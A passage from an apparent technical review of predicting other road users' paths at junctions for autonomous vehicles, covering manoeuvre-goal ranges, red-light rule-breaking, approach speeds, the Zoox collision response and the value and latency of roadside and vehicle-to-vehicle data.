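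The manoeuvre goals are distance ranges based on the size of the junction. For six modes at a junction 40 m across, the ranges would be 0–1 m, 1–10 m, 10–20 m, 20–30 m, 30–40 m and more than 40 m. The shortest range represents stopping and the longest represents crossing the whole junction. I2XTraj estimates a probability for each range before it predicts the paths, which helps its predictions cover different manoeuvres.

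These inputs do not remove all the uncertainty. In one scene with a red light, V2X-RECT still predicted both that a car would stop and that it would drive through. The researchers blame this on a shortage of signal data. V2X-RECT also did worse when vehicles turned without keeping to their lanes, probably because it relies heavily on the map.

The car also has to know which light applies to it. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition* (2025) adds a module for this to LMDrive, a driving system based on a language model. LMDrive's driving score in simulation was 46.1 with the full module and 43.1 without the part that selects the relevant light. Most of the gain came from the car completing more of each route, while the score for avoiding infractions hardly changed.

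Training a vehicle to obey signals better can lower its benchmark score. *DriveZero* (2026) added a reward for stopping at red lights when training a driving network. Red-light violations fell from 3.88% to 2.03%, but all six overall driving scores also fell because nuPlan's score doesn't include red-light violations. This result is about the ego vehicle's driving, not forecasts of other road users.

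### Allowing for drivers who break the rules

A predictor can allow for rule-breaking by giving illegal paths a small starting probability, then updating it from the driver's movement. Suppose 1% of drivers in a right-turn lane go straight on. Of those, half are still at 40 mph when they are 20 m from the corner, compared with 0.1% of drivers who turn. For a vehicle still at that speed, the probability of going straight on is

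0.01 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) = 83%

If the predictor removes illegal paths from the start, their probability is zero and no amount of evidence can raise it.

These numbers are invented, and little published evidence shows how much such a model improves forecasts at real junctions. Common tests can even discourage using one. *Evaluating Generative Vehicle Trajectory Models for Traffic Intersection Dynamics* (2025) checks whether generated paths run red lights. This is useful for finding unrealistic behaviour in a simulator, but a predictor that never forecasts a violation could get a perfect result. A fairer test would compare the predicted rate of violations with the real rate, and check whether the predictor identifies the drivers who commit them.

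### Slower approaches

A lower speed gives the car more time to recover from a wrong forecast. At 45 mph, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² after a half-second delay needs 39 m to stop, compared with 25 m at 35 mph. If the driver at the driveway stops unexpectedly when the robotaxi is 30 m away, the robotaxi can stop in time at 35 mph but not at 45 mph.

After its collision, Zoox paused all driverless driving and used simulation to confirm that the problem occurred only above 40 mph. Two days after the crash, it resumed service in areas with lower maximum speeds, about a week before it finished updating its software. The simulation supports lowering speed as a temporary remedy for that fault, but Zoox has not published a measured reduction in crashes. Driving slowly on a fast road also creates a risk of being hit from behind.

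Road designers can lower speeds for everyone. FHWA (2022) recommends junction designs that slow vehicles, separate road users and remove conflict points. A robotaxi company can avoid some conflict points by choosing routes with fewer unprotected left turns, though this makes trips longer.

### Roadside sensors and messages between vehicles

On one dataset of difficult intersections, the predictor V2X-RECT had a final error of 0.52 m when it used only the autonomous vehicle's own data. Adding data from roadside sensors cut this to 0.43 m, and adding data from other vehicles cut it to 0.41 m. The benefit depends on how the predictor combines the data. On another dataset, the error of an older predictor, HiVT, fell only from 2.16 m to 2.11 m when it received roadside tracks, and its miss rate stayed at 31%.

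Roadside forecasts also arrive late. Bang and colleagues' system took 194 ms from lidar data to risk assessment, and a radio link would add more delay. In tests of I2XTraj, a delay of 100 ms raised the average error for one road user from 0.76 m to 0.84 m, and a delay of 500 ms raised it to 1.87 m. Randomly removing half of the track data raised the error to 0.91 m.

Vehicles using the European standard broadcast their positions one to ten times a second. When Gadzhiev and Morochko trained a separate network for each rate, the error was 3.1% higher at five messages a second than at ten, and 20.3% higher at one. The error grew far more when they gave the network trained on ten positions a second only five messages a second and filled the gaps by repeating each vehicle's last position. That error was 7.44 m, and drawing a straight line between the reported positions instead reduced it to 3.12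 m.

Extra sensors help most when the car cannot see another road user. Neither Cruise nor Zoox reported that the other vehicle was hidden, and more frequent position messages would not have shown what its driver intended.
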